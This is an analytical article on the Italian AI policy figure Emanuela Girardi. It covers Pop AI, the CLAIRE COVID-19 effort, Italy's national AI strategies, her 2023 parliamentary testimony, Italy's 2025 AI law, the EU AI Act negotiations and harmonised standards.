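# Emanuela Girardi on AI governance, standards and Italian AI policy

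## Her path into AI policy and the founding of Pop AI

Emanuela Girardi is an Italian technology manager who has worked on AI since 2018, when she founded Pop AI (Popular Artificial Intelligence), a Turin non-profit that explains AI to the public. She was a member of the expert group that drafted proposals for Italy's first national AI strategy, and later became president of Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, the European Commission's private partner in a research programme. In the same period, the European Union passed the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, and Italy adopted a strategy and then its own AI law.

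Girardi's views are of interest largely because she works across research laboratories, companies, government and the general public, and is not an AI researcher by training. This position also makes her views hard to study, because most of the texts that carry her name are the joint work of a committee, network or association, and it is often impossible to tell which sentences are hers.

### Career and roles

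Girardi studied business administration at Bocconi University in Milan, then took a master's degree at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium through a programme shared by several European management schools. The fullest account of her early career is *Emanuela Girardi*, a profile from the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA), the country's scientific society for the field. She began in mobile telecoms, fibre broadband and video streaming, and lived in several European countries and the United States. Later she managed an Italian company in the car trade, where she introduced new technology and worked on the firm's digital transformation. None of these jobs has a published date.

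Pop AI was founded in 2018, according to SIDO's *Emanuela Girardi*, a speaker page from a Lyon technology fair. By March 2020, Girardi was appearing in public as a member of the Italian government's expert group, according to the speaker list in ITIF's *How Can the European AI Community Respond to the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2020). She won an Inspiring Fifty award for women in technology in 2021. By 2023 she was president of Adra, according to EOSC Future's *Emanuela Girardi*, a page for a research symposium.

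Her other posts are harder to date. Adra's *Emanuela Girardi* and IOT Solutions World Congress' *Emanuela Girardi*, a 2025 speaker page, list her as founder and chief executive of AI Value, but neither explains what the company does. According to AIM Congress' *Emanuela Girardi*, she teaches AI and sustainable development on a master's course at the Politecnico di Torino, sits on the advisory board of CAIRNE (a European network of AI research laboratories formerly called CLAIRE), and is vice-president of the Italian branch of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed forum on internet policy. None of these biographies mentions the European AI Alliance, the European Commission's consultation forum on AI. Membership would be a minor credential, since anyone can join.

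Girardi's biographies differ on her role at AIxIA. Womentech's *Emanuela Girardi* lists her on the association's board of directors, while AIM Congress lists her on its industrial board. Adra mentions "boards" without saying which, and AIxIA's own profile lists neither. The difference is most likely due to timing. Womentech describes her as a member of Adra's executive committee and AIM Congress describes her as Adra's president, so the Womentech text is probably older, and she may have held the two AIxIA posts one after the other. One of the event organisers may also have made a mistake. A new board of directors took office at AIxIA on 1 January 2026 (AIxIA, 2026), so even an accurate older listing may be out of date.

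### What Pop AI does

Pop AI aims to make AI "understandable and usable by all people", in the words of AI-LEAP, a university project in which it is a partner. It favours hands-on teaching, promotes the benefits of AI, and tries to make people aware of the risks and how to manage them. According to EOSC Future, its audience is primarily the general public, but also includes companies.

AI-LEAP is the best documented of its activities. The universities of Turin, Naples Federico II and Eastern Piedmont began it in 2023, to teach people about AI and to use AI in teaching them. Two foundations pay for it, Compagnia di San Paolo and Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. (Girardi sits on the board of Compagnia di San Paolo's schools foundation; nothing suggests that this affected the grant.)

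Pop AI takes part in two of the project's three branches. The Turin branch works with children. According to AI-LEAP's *Project*, the researchers train basic abilities that children already have and that machine learning also requires, such as thinking about which things could or could not belong to a category. Choosing training examples for an image classifier takes much the same thinking. The researchers also want to test each child's level so they can adapt the lessons. Pop AI and the education company Treccani Futura are responsible for bringing the findings and tools into schools.

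The other branch trains doctors in decision-support software built on clinical guidelines that a computer can interpret. *AI-LEAP*, a page by the project's outside evaluator, FBK-IRVAPP, lists Pop AI and the research department of a hospital in Alessandria as local partners.

Pop AI has also worked directly with the public. After AI-LEAP's first year, Pop AI helped organise an open meeting at the Piazza dei Mestieri in Turin, where the researchers presented their first results. The meeting's Italian title, given in AI-LEAP's *Events and Labs*, means roughly "knowing and overcoming fears of AI in order to use it safely". On 1 March 2023 Girardi gave a remote talk about the association to a workshop on machine learning in citizen science. The programme entry, ICTP's *PoPAI* (2023), has no abstract, so the content of her talk is unknown.

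AI literacy is largely missing from teacher education, according to Piccione and Massa's *From teacher training to classroom activities*, which describes AI training for teachers in Piedmont, Pop AI's home region. This leaves a gap for an association like Pop AI to fill. It is unclear whether Pop AI has narrowed that gap, because it appears to have published no figures on how many people it has taught or what they learned.

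### The pandemic talks and papers

Girardi has published very little under her own name on AI ethics or trustworthy AI, and there seems to be no article or book chapter by her alone. The available material is a series of talks and co-signed texts from 2020 and early 2021, all about COVID-19. These are the best evidence of how she argued in those years.

CLAIRE launched a volunteer effort against COVID-19 on 20 March 2020, with Girardi among the coordinators. Eleven days later she spoke at a webinar of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF. The moderator, Chivot, summarised her case in *How Can the European AI Community Respond to the COVID-19 Crisis?*. Girardi argued that models trained on intensive-care data could help doctors triage patients and choose therapies, and that AI could schedule hospital work, allocate respirators and masks, and forecast the spread of the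 virus. She also said tracking systems could identify suspected carriers and the people they had met. Both she and the other panellist saw access to good data as the obstacle, and Girardi pointed to an EU-level data-sharing agreement as an important step. Chivot also called for lighter regulation of health companies, a view the summary does not attribute to Girardi.

The list was optimistic for the second week of a volunteer project. *The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative*, a journal paper by Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2021), describes what the volunteers then did. Girardi is the fourth of its fourteen authors, with Pop AI in Turin as her affiliation.

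About 150 researchers had signed up by the end of March 2020, and they divided into seven groups. The largest, with 47 or 48 members, worked on CT scans and X-rays, and the smallest, with five, worked on robotics. Together, the volunteers first produced a catalogue of 129 resources, including 30 datasets and 21 open funding calls. The bioinformatics group released a curated network of data on proteins, genes, drugs and the virus's interactions with its human host, to help researchers find existing drugs that might work against COVID-19. The scheduling group worked with the Galliera hospital in Genoa on staff rotas and the use of operating theatres. Other volunteers studied whether self-reported symptoms could forecast events, and how misinformation spread on social media.

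The imaging group had found that many published diagnostic models were hard to compare, so it planned to run the main public ones on the main public datasets against a common baseline, which required supercomputers. *Bringing AI pipelines onto cloud-HPC* (2021) came out of this work and thanks Girardi and Gianluca Bontempi for their support as coordinators. This fairly reflects her role, which was to organise the scientists and speak for them.

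The volunteers delivered the drug dataset within two months. *Covid19/IT the digital side of Covid19*, an outside survey of Italy's digital response, noted that the imaging group's own survey results were still unpublished, either under review or incomplete. Apart from the Genoa collaboration, which was still under way when the paper appeared, none of these accounts describes a hospital or ministry that changed what it did because of the volunteers' work.

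The paper is frank about the reasons. Medical experts were too busy with the pandemic to advise, so teams had to define the problems themselves, and the fastest were those that stayed close to what they already knew. Data on COVID-19 followed no common standard. Many hospitals lacked the computers and software to run advanced AI at all. From this Bontempi and colleagues drew seven recommendations:

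- Qualified volunteers should not let the difficulty of reaching the authorities put them off.
- Crisis planners should take volunteer experts into account.
- Teams should settle ethics, standards and data management at the start, and consider open licences.
- Europe should build a shared data space and open medical data to science, while protecting anonymity, dignity and human rights.
- Europe should set up a very large central hub for AI.
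- Hospitals and AI researchers should form stable partnerships before the next crisis.
- Scientists should learn the collaboration tools that software companies use every day.

Most of these follow directly from what went wrong, but the hub does so less clearly, if at all. The paper's case for it is that big institutes such as Germany's Robert Koch Institute could redeploy their staff quickly and gave governments a single point of contact. Yet the paper's evidence is about a loose network that recruited 150 people in under two weeks, and several of its authors held posts in CLAIRE, which had an obvious interest in the scale of European AI research. A hub may still be a good idea, but the pandemic effort is weak evidence for it.

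A shorter article for a general audience makes the same argument in less detail. *The CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative* (Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2020), which Girardi also co-authored, blames the trouble with data on unclear privacy rules and incompatible collection policies. It calls for standing arrangements to mobilise experts in an emergency, and for data-sharing systems with privacy built into the design. A submission to the Internet Governance Forum repeats the request almost word for word.

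At a CLAIRE webinar in July 2020, Girardi named two lessons (Quinto, 2020, *CLAIRE COVID-19 taskforce webinar*). She said AI projects need "a multidisciplinary approach", meaning that AI researchers have to work closely with experts in the field concerned, and that Europe needs better coordination to share good practice in AI and health. Six months later, in an interview introduced in *CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative Video Series* (Tahovská, 2021), she looked ahead to a second phase. She spoke of using AI to analyse and improve Europe's vaccination plan and of a European initiative on AI in health. It is unclear whether either went ahead.

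### Does understanding AI make it safer to use?

Pop AI rests on the idea that people have to understand AI in order to use it safely. Girardi has not defended this idea at length in print. Her partners give the fullest defence in *Fondazione CSP*, the University of Turin's description of AI-LEAP. It argues that AI is advancing much faster than public knowledge of even its basic principles, and that people who lack the concepts look at it with suspicion or admiration. Once they learn the concepts, it argues, they stop being intimidated, become informed users, and may even help design the systems.

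The argument is strongest when the user has the power to disagree with the machine. A doctor who knows that a recommendation comes from a coded guideline can see when a patient falls outside it and overrule the recommendation. A pupil who has learned that a classifier depends on the examples it was trained on has reason to distrust it on an unusual case.

It is much weaker for the uses that Girardi herself listed in March 2020. When a hospital uses a model to help triage patients, those patients are not users of AI in any ordinary sense and cannot check the intensive-care data behind the decision. A person whom a tracking system marks as a suspected carrier does not become safer by understanding how the system works. These people depend on engineers to test the model and on legislators to limit what the authorities may do with it. Bontempi and colleagues warned that emergency systems are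 easy to build and may be "difficult to dial back" afterwards, which would reduce privacy. They proposed standards and legal frameworks, and did not offer public education as a substitute. Chivot's summary of the March webinar records no such warning from Girardi, but the summary is short.

General education also cannot teach ordinary users to notice when somebody has tampered with a model. Italy's AI law, the *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), makes cybersecurity throughout a system's life an essential precondition for the rights and principles it sets out, so the work of securing AI systems falls to those who build and run them.

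It is also odd to treat fear as the thing to overcome. A good lesson will remove mistaken fears of AI, but some fears are sound, including the worry about emergency surveillance in a paper Girardi co-wrote. A person who understands AI better might reasonably become more worried about certain uses of it. Pop AI's stated aims are compatible with this, since they include awareness of risks and the chance for citizens to participate actively in a digital society. On this reading, literacy helps people demand good rules as well as use good products, which seems the more defensible version of the idea. Girardi's work on national strategy suggests that she never thought education would be enough on its own.

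There is still no evidence to settle the narrower question. In January 2025 the Naples branch of the project, in which Pop AI is not a partner, began trials with fourth- and fifth-year primary classes. Over two or three hours, the children learn some theory and then train the neural networks of small robots on a virtual farm. According to AI-LEAP (2025), the researchers measure attitudes to AI and robotics, grasp of basic concepts, executive functions (the mental skills behind planning and self-control) and how easy the software is to use. The announcement has no results, and none of these measures would show whether a child goes on to use AI more safely, for instance by catching a wrong answer or keeping private information out of a chatbot. FBK-IRVAPP, which is evaluating the whole project, specialises in estimating what a programme changed compared with what would have happened without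 it. It could test the claim if someone measured behaviour as well as knowledge.

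## Italy's AI strategy and her 2023 criticism of it

Girardi began working on government policy within months of founding Pop AI. In autumn 2018 Italy's Ministry of Economic Development (MISE) advertised for up to 30 experts to help draft a national AI strategy. MISE's call, *The Ministry sets up a Group of experts*, set aside ten places for companies working in AI, ten for researchers and think tanks, and ten for workers, the professions, consumers and the rest of civil society. The ministry formed the group at the end of that year, according to *Consultazione strategia nazionale intelligenza artificiale*, the government's 2019 consultation draft.

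The experts met six times between January and May 2019. Their report, MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), lists Girardi among the 30 members, alongside the roboticist Giorgio Metta, the computer-vision researcher Rita Cucchiara, the trade unionist Marco Bentivogli and the theologian Paolo Benanti. It also cautions that the proposals were the work of independent experts and did not bind the government.

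### What the experts proposed

The experts made 82 recommendations, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. For industry, they wanted Italy to concentrate on embedded AI, which runs inside machines and connected devices rather than in a distant data centre. Italy already had the factories and the machine builders, so this looked like a field where it could compete.

The experts' main proposal was an Italian Institute for Artificial Intelligence (I3A), modelled on bodies such as Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer institutes. They planned for about 1,000 staff, with 600 in central laboratories and the rest in ten centres linked to universities. It would cost the state about €80 million a year from the fifth year on. A separate, mostly private company would turn its research into products. The experts also wanted more computing power. They estimated that Italy had 1.2% of the world's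 supercomputing capacity and could double its own capacity for about €35 million.

To improve skills, they proposed a right to training for every worker, employed or unemployed, better-prepared teachers, applied AI courses in technical institutes, and tax relief for firms that hired people with doctorates. A committee from several ministries would run the strategy and evaluate it every three years.

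In 2019 the group advised against "una strada alternativa a quella continentale", a path separate from Europe's. But it also asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for AI, as for cars, with a national fund to pay victims when nobody else could. This would have been a substantial national rule, so following Europe still left room for Italian law.

The final version came out in July 2020. According to ScaleUp Italy's *Italian AI National Strategy* (2020), the experts estimated that the first five years would need €888 million of public money and €605 million of private money. Nearly half of the public money, €420 million, would support 1,600 projects for doctoral students, researchers and professors.

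Girardi's AIxIA biography credits her with having "co-written the Italian AI strategy", which is true of all 30 members. The report does not attribute chapters to individuals, so her own contribution is unclear. A few recommendations resemble Pop AI's programme, above all a travelling AI festival that would explain to citizens what AI is, what it offers, what its risks are and how to manage them. Her 2023 slides describe what schools should teach in almost the same words. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that she contributed to the passages on public education.

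### How the institute got lost

In September 2020 the government chose Turin as the institute's headquarters. In an opinion piece, *Il Grande Piano senza Grandi imprese*, the Turin economist Pietro Terna (2021) wrote that the institute was compensation for Turin, which had wanted to host a section of the European patent court, but the government had put Milan forward instead. Greco (2020), in *Intelligenza artificiale a Torino «L'industria detterà le priorità»*, reported that by October a city councillor was promising a dossier in January on the site and on 600 scientific hires.

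Drafts of Italy's recovery plan, its programme for spending the EU's post-pandemic funds, circulated until 24 April 2021 with AI first in a list of fields that would get national research centres. The version that reached Parliament two days later omitted AI from the list. AIxIA (2021) reacted with "sconcerto e delusione" (dismay and disappointment) and asked Parliament to restore it. The association pointed out that Germany and France had carried out their strategies while Italy had postponed everything for lack of funds.

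Terna had heard a kinder explanation, that ministers removed AI from the plan so that they could give Turin the institute through a separate measure. But he also complained more broadly that the plan used the word "industry" 53 times and never next to "artificial intelligence", although factory maintenance was among AI's most promising uses.

The government had also produced its own *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2020), but AIxIA wrote in April 2021 that Italy had still not officially launched a strategy. Italy did so in November 2021 with the government's *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021). Nine people helped to draft it, including Cucchiara, Barbara Caputo and Michela Milano, who had served on the ministry expert group. Girardi was not among the nine.

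### What she told the labour committee

Two years later the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies held an inquiry into AI and work. Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025), the committee's final report, records that it heard representatives of Adra on 15 November 2023. The slides for that day name Girardi as Adra's president. They are the fullest statement of her views on Italian policy, but they are terse and may omit qualifications she made aloud.

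Girardi (2023) argued that Italy had played no significant international role in AI because no government had made AI a strategic priority. She said the country had three strategies but no plan to carry them out, and that it lacked a national institute, a dedicated budget, an AI ministry and an AI team in government. She thought the budget should be on the order of billions of euros.

She does not name the three strategies, but they are most likely the 2019 draft, the 2020 strategy and the 2021 programme. If so, her complaint is a little unfair to the 2021 programme, which set out 24 policies for a three-year period. Her complaint about the missing team was also slightly out of date. Six days before the hearing, the government had presented a 13-member committee to write a new strategy, according to *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a press release from AgID, the state's digital agency.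 Gianluigi Greco, the president of AIxIA, led the committee, whose members included Cucchiara and Benanti but not Girardi. Still, her point was about the lack of a team to carry out a strategy, and this was a committee of professors chosen to write one.

Her main remedy was training. She wanted firms to train their employees in AI as a condition of receiving money from a future industrial plan. The state would recruit AI experts into public administration, work out how many specialists the country needed, and attract students, especially women, to the right courses. Schools would teach safe and informed use of AI once teachers had been trained. She warned that people without digital skills would be "i nuovi poveri" (the new poor).

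The condition on public funds is the most interesting of these ideas, because it would cost the state little and reach firms that would never volunteer. It could also become a formality, since a small manufacturer that wants a subsidy for a new machine will buy the cheapest course that satisfies the rule. The slides do not specify what the training would have to contain or who would check it.

She also proposed using AI to reduce deaths at work, which she put at 1,090 in 2022, or about three a day. Sensors would predict faults, stop machines before they failed, and monitor how workers interact with them so that the system could raise an alarm. This is plausible, and it fits the embedded AI that the experts had favoured in 2019, but the slides include no trial or estimate of how many deaths it would prevent. Many fatal accidents, such as falls from roofs or road crashes, do not involve a machine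 that a sensor could stop. A system that records what workers do all day can also be used to discipline them, a risk the slides don't mention.

### Her evidence on work

Most of the numbers in the slides are forecasts. Girardi told the deputies that generative AI could affect more than 40% of occupations within three years, expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and add 7% to world GDP. Exposure means that AI could do some of a job's tasks, not that the job will disappear. According to the same slide, 9% of jobs are at risk of complete elimination. The three-year window closed in November 2026, but "could affect" is so vague that hardly any outcome would have refuted the forecast.

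The strongest evidence Girardi cited is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard Business School and elsewhere. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some of the consultants had to invent a new shoe and plan its launch, in 18 small tasks. Those with GPT-4 finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher. Girardi reported these figures correctly.

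She left out the other half of the experiment. The researchers gave the remaining consultants a business problem designed to be beyond GPT-4. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but a careful reading of the interview notes pointed to another. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with between 60% and 70% of those with AI. The "jagged frontier" of the title refers to the fact that, of two tasks of similar difficulty for a person, the model may be able to do only one, and the user cannot easily tell which.

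This omission weakened her case for compulsory training, which firms would hardly need if AI simply made everyone faster and better. The study's best evidence for teaching people when to distrust the tool is that some consultants trusted a wrong answer, although the short introduction to prompting did not protect them.

She also told the deputies that the least qualified employees gained the most. In the experiment, the consultants who gained the most had scored below the median on an initial task, but they had still been hired by one of the world's most selective employers. The result may hold for a clerk in a small Italian firm, but the study did not test it.

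These results are for GPT-4 in 2023. Today's models are far more capable, and the problem the consultants got wrong would be a poor guide to where the frontier is now. Later evidence on whether such gains appear outside experiments is less encouraging. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average and had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations.

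*L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a Bank of Italy paper from July, could not yet identify a systematic effect on productivity among the Italian firms that had adopted AI. Its simulations give future gains of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points a year. The low end would be a modest help, while the high end would transform an economy that has barely grown in decades. The slides were probably right that AI matters a great deal for Italian work, but wrong about how soon.

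### Which gaps have closed

The lack of an institute is the gap that has most clearly closed. Turin now has the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry (AI4I). According to the encyclopaedia entry *Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry*, it is due to be the main Italian recipient of money from InvestAI, an EU investment initiative. AI4I is narrower than I3A, the institute the experts designed, which would also have worked on health, public administration and culture. But the experts thought Italy's advantage lay in industry, and industry is also where Terna complained of a gap.

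Girardi's complaint about strategies without a plan is harder to judge. The committee of 13 finished its work, and in July 2024 the government published the full text of the *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, a fourth strategy by Girardi's count. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 2024-2026 Strategy* lists seven sectors of particular interest, from manufacturing and tourism to banking, health and the protection of personal safety. A list that covers so much of the economy does not establish priorities. In March 2026, Fondazione Leonardo's *L'Italia nell'era dell'IA* presented further recommendations in a matrix with performance indicators and the bodies responsible, the kind of document one would expect an executive plan to have made unnecessary.

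Italy has no AI ministry, and I doubt that it needs one. The experts of 2019 wanted a committee across ministries instead, a sensible choice because AI policy affects schools, hospitals, factories and courts. Italy now has a clearer division of labour. Under Law 132/2025 of 23 September 2025, the prime minister's department for digital transformation prepares the national strategy and monitors its implementation, while the digital agency AgID and the national cybersecurity agency act as the national authorities for AI. That answers most of the complaint about a missing team, at least on paper.

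Her criticism of the strategy's funding has held up best. Some public money was already available when she spoke: the recovery plan had provided more than €100 million for FAIR, a research partnership of universities and companies. The 2025 law then allowed up to €1 billion of public investment in companies. This is venture capital that must also cover cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications, and it does not pay for teachers or for experts in ministries, so it is not equivalent to the billions she had asked for. As the bill neared approval, Manuelli (2025), in *Arriva la legge italiana per l'IA*, warned that it might never be applied without dedicated funds. He proposed setting aside part of the defence budget for AI with both civil and military uses.

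The Bank of Italy paper recommends helping firms through the process of adoption, supporting specialised suppliers, and investing in legal certainty, data sharing and easier access to computing centres. These measures are closer to the 2019 proposals than to a large general fund, and the paper advises against relying on subsidies that go to almost any firm that applies. The law promotes AI training for workers and employers but does not make it a condition of public funding.

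### Should Italy have regulated at all?

Girardi wrote little about regulation. She called it important but said that Europe was there to handle it and that several international initiatives were already under way. She added, "Non si può regolamentare in Italia" (literally "one cannot regulate in Italy"). EU negotiators had not yet agreed on the AI Act at the time.

Less than two years later, Parliament passed Law 132/2025, which has been in force since 10 October 2025. Taken literally, her line is incompatible with the law, but she may have meant only that Italy should not write a rival to the AI Act, as the expert group had advised in 2019. I think this milder reading is more likely, because the same slide urgently calls for a "systemic" government approach to AI, which is difficult to imagine without any legislation. No source shows what she thinks of the law itself.

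The case for a national law starts with the limits of the AI Act, which leaves some matters to member states, including the choice of national authorities. The Camera dei deputati noted that the Act also expressly allows them to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better. Other subjects, such as criminal law, fall largely outside the Act. It was for the Italian Parliament to decide whether to make spreading a harmful deepfake a crime, and it is now punishable by one to five years in prison. According to the labour committee, earlier Italian legislation had permitted AI in particular sectors without setting out principles to protect citizens or giving them adequate remedies.

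She would probably have had no objection to much of the law. It requires courts and officials to interpret its provisions in line with EU law, and one article commits public authorities to promoting AI to raise productivity, especially among the very small firms that make up most of the Italian economy. It also sets up an observatory on AI at work to monitor the labour market and identify the sectors most affected. The deputies had spent eight months hearing forecasts like those in her slides, and the observatory could eventually replace some of those forecasts with data.

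Lawyers and accountants in Italy may use AI only to support their own work, which must remain predominant, and they must tell clients about it. The Harvard experiment offers some support for these rules, since people with good judgment accepted wrong answers from AI. But the AI Act does not impose the same duty on French or German competitors, and a single European regulation is supposed to prevent such small differences across 27 countries. The requirement that human work predominate is also hard to apply when AI can draft most of a contract and the lawyer checks it.

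Critics in Italy mostly objected to how the law was made and who would enforce it. The trade union confederation CGIL, in *Audizione presso le Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025), opposed delegating so much to the government on a technology that would change work and society so deeply. Manuelli wanted independent authorities, but AgID and the cybersecurity agency both answer to the government. Their lack of independence is a serious weakness because the law also governs how the state uses AI.

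On balance, Italy was right to legislate. It had to name the authorities and settle the criminal law itself, because the EU could not. Girardi's warning applies better to the parts of the law that add duties where EU rules already exist. It applies even more to the order of events, since Italy found it easier to pass a law than to fund the programme that she and 29 others had costed five years earlier.

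## The EU AI Act and the standards that put it into practice

Girardi gave a talk in Madrid about the AI Act two months before she told the deputies to leave regulation to Europe. Her slides, *Regulating AI in the EU and impacts on the research sector* (2023), are her fullest known account of the law.

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Volpato (2024), in *Il ruolo delle norme armonizzate nell’attuazione del regolamento sull’intelligenza artificiale*, describes four categories: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Act bans the first category, which includes social scoring by governments. The high-risk category covers a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in products like machinery and medical devices. Makers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that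 they comply before they sell the systems. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency duties, so a chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, is minimal-risk and has no new duties of this kind.

### What she said in Madrid

On 20 September 2023, Girardi spoke at a symposium on research. She began with geopolitics, using charts from Stanford's AI Index on research, private investment and proposed laws. One slide reduces the "global AI race" to three approaches. In the first, China aims to lead the world by 2030. In the second, big technology companies drive innovation, presumably in the United States. The third, plainly Europe's, is "trustworthy & humancentric AI".

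She explained trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, the definition in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Another slide has the question "Do you fear or trust AI?" A list of signatories near it includes Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The list is almost certainly from that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. The slides do not include her own answer to the question.

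Girardi briefly and accurately describes the Act as setting four levels of risk, with measures in proportion to each. Her warmest words about it, "On AI, trust is a must, not a nice to have", repeat what Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, said when she presented the proposal in 2021. The next sentence, on new global norms, closely follows the same statement, so neither is good evidence of what Girardi herself thought.

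On the law's effects, she cited a December 2022 survey of start-ups by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI. It found that 33% of their products could count as high-risk, and that two thirds of respondents expected the Act to harm AI innovation in Europe. These figures show that founders were worried, but they are weak evidence of the law's effects because the founders were judging a draft and had an interest in lighter rules. The final text also exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow preparatory task.

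Girardi told the researchers in the room that EU institutions "assure us" that the Act applies only to commercial uses and does not restrict science. She was right to attribute this claim to the institutions rather than make it herself, because it is too broad. The final Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and most development work before a product goes on the market. But it covers police forces and other public bodies that sell nothing, and it can apply to a laboratory that tests a high-risk product on people in real conditions.

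She gave her own judgement on a single slide, where she called for a "balance" between regulation and innovation. Few people would disagree with that, and the slide does not specify where the balance lies. Her choice of evidence is a slightly better guide to her view. She gave figures for the worries of start-ups but none for the harms the law might prevent, which suggests concern about the burden on innovators. However, she was speaking as president of an association of companies and research organisations, and may have chosen her material to suit that role. No later statement by her on the final Act has been found.

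### The dispute over foundation models

By November 2023, negotiators were stuck on whether to regulate foundation models themselves or only the products that other companies build on them. France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct for the models' makers instead of binding duties.

Industry groups wanted a light touch. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), published on 23 November, the heads of more than 30 associations supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. They made three main arguments:

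- The Act was meant to regulate dangerous uses of AI, whatever the technology, and a foundation model has no single use.
- Nobody could measure which models were "high-impact", so a special category for them would soon be out of date.
- Europe was already behind. Only 8% of its companies used AI, and a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market under the Act.

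They wanted companies along the supply chain to share information and settle between themselves who was responsible for what.

Three days later AIxIA and eight other Italian scientific bodies published the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023), calling for binding rules. The signatories argued that without duties on the makers of generative models, the whole burden of compliance would fall on the small firms that build products on those models. A small firm cannot inspect how a large foreign company trained its model, so it cannot guarantee that the result is robust or transparent. The signatories dismissed voluntary codes because nobody can be punished for breaking them. They called light but certain regulation a "scudo" (shield) for European industry.

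The scientists had the better argument. Only the maker knows what data went into a model and how it performed in testing, and a firm of 50 people has little power to obtain that information by contract. DIGITALEUROPE's own cost figure strengthens their case, because a firm already facing a €300,000 bill can least afford to investigate someone else's model. The letter was vaguer about which rules were needed and did not estimate their cost.

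Cucchiara and Milano, both from the ministry expert group, signed the letter, as did Bengio and Russell. AIxIA signed as an institution, which does not commit its individual members. No source shows whether Girardi supported the letter.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that gave both sides part of what they wanted. Every maker of a general-purpose model, the Act's term for a foundation model, must document it, give firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's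 basic arithmetic steps.

So for most models the industry groups got something close to the transparency rules they had asked for, and the scientists got legal duties backed by fines. The threshold also shows that lawmakers could find a measurable criterion. But computing power is a rough proxy for what a model can do, because better training methods achieve more with less of it. The groups were also right that any fixed figure would become outdated, though the Act lets the Commission change the threshold.

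Voluntary codes remain, but in a different role. Until harmonised standards exist, a developer can follow an approved code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties. Most of the largest developers have signed the code, though Meta has not.

### How a standard carries out the law

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are deliberately general. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Since 1985, EU legislators have often written only the essential requirements for a product into law and left the technical detail to private standards bodies.

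The process began on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, when the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for ten standards. They cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission left out ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, although Volpato considers it the most obviously competent of the three. This was probably because of a dispute over ETSI's voting system, which the Commission thinks gives non-European companies too much influence.

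JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, then writes the drafts. National standards bodies send experts to it and vote on the results. Italy takes part in CEN through UNI, whose affiliate UNINFO handles information technology. The Italian committee on AI is UNI/CT 533. Its president, Domenico Squillace, was also an executive at IBM Italy when he explained the system to a workshop at AgID. In his slides, *Normiamo l’AI*, Squillace (2023) stressed that anyone may take part and urged the audience to join.

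AI seems to be a small part of UNI's work. UNI (2026) counted 2,343 Italian experts in European technical bodies in 2025, yet its lists of the year's main national and European themes include algae, bicycles and lifts but not AI. This may be because UNINFO is responsible for AI.

Once a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to comment and vote on it. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request and, if satisfied, publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The text itself is under copyright and companies normally have to buy it, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public must have free access to harmonised standards.

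Publication of a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities have to assume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but Volpato notes that this is usually difficult and expensive, and that the EU courts have treated some voluntary standards as binding in practice.

Risk management is a good example of what a standard has to add. Suppose a small firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 9 of the Act requires the firm to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the risk that the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The firm must estimate that risk in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. It must then reduce the risk, test the system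 against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must repeat the process as evidence comes in from customers.

A firm could read these requirements and still not know how to meet them. Two international standards offer some help. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI. Squillace reported that JTC 21 found them insufficient because Europe needed a standard that put risks to individuals first. If a hiring system produces a biased ranking, the company risks a lawsuit or a lost customer, but Article 9 is meant to protect the applicant who loses the job because of the bias.

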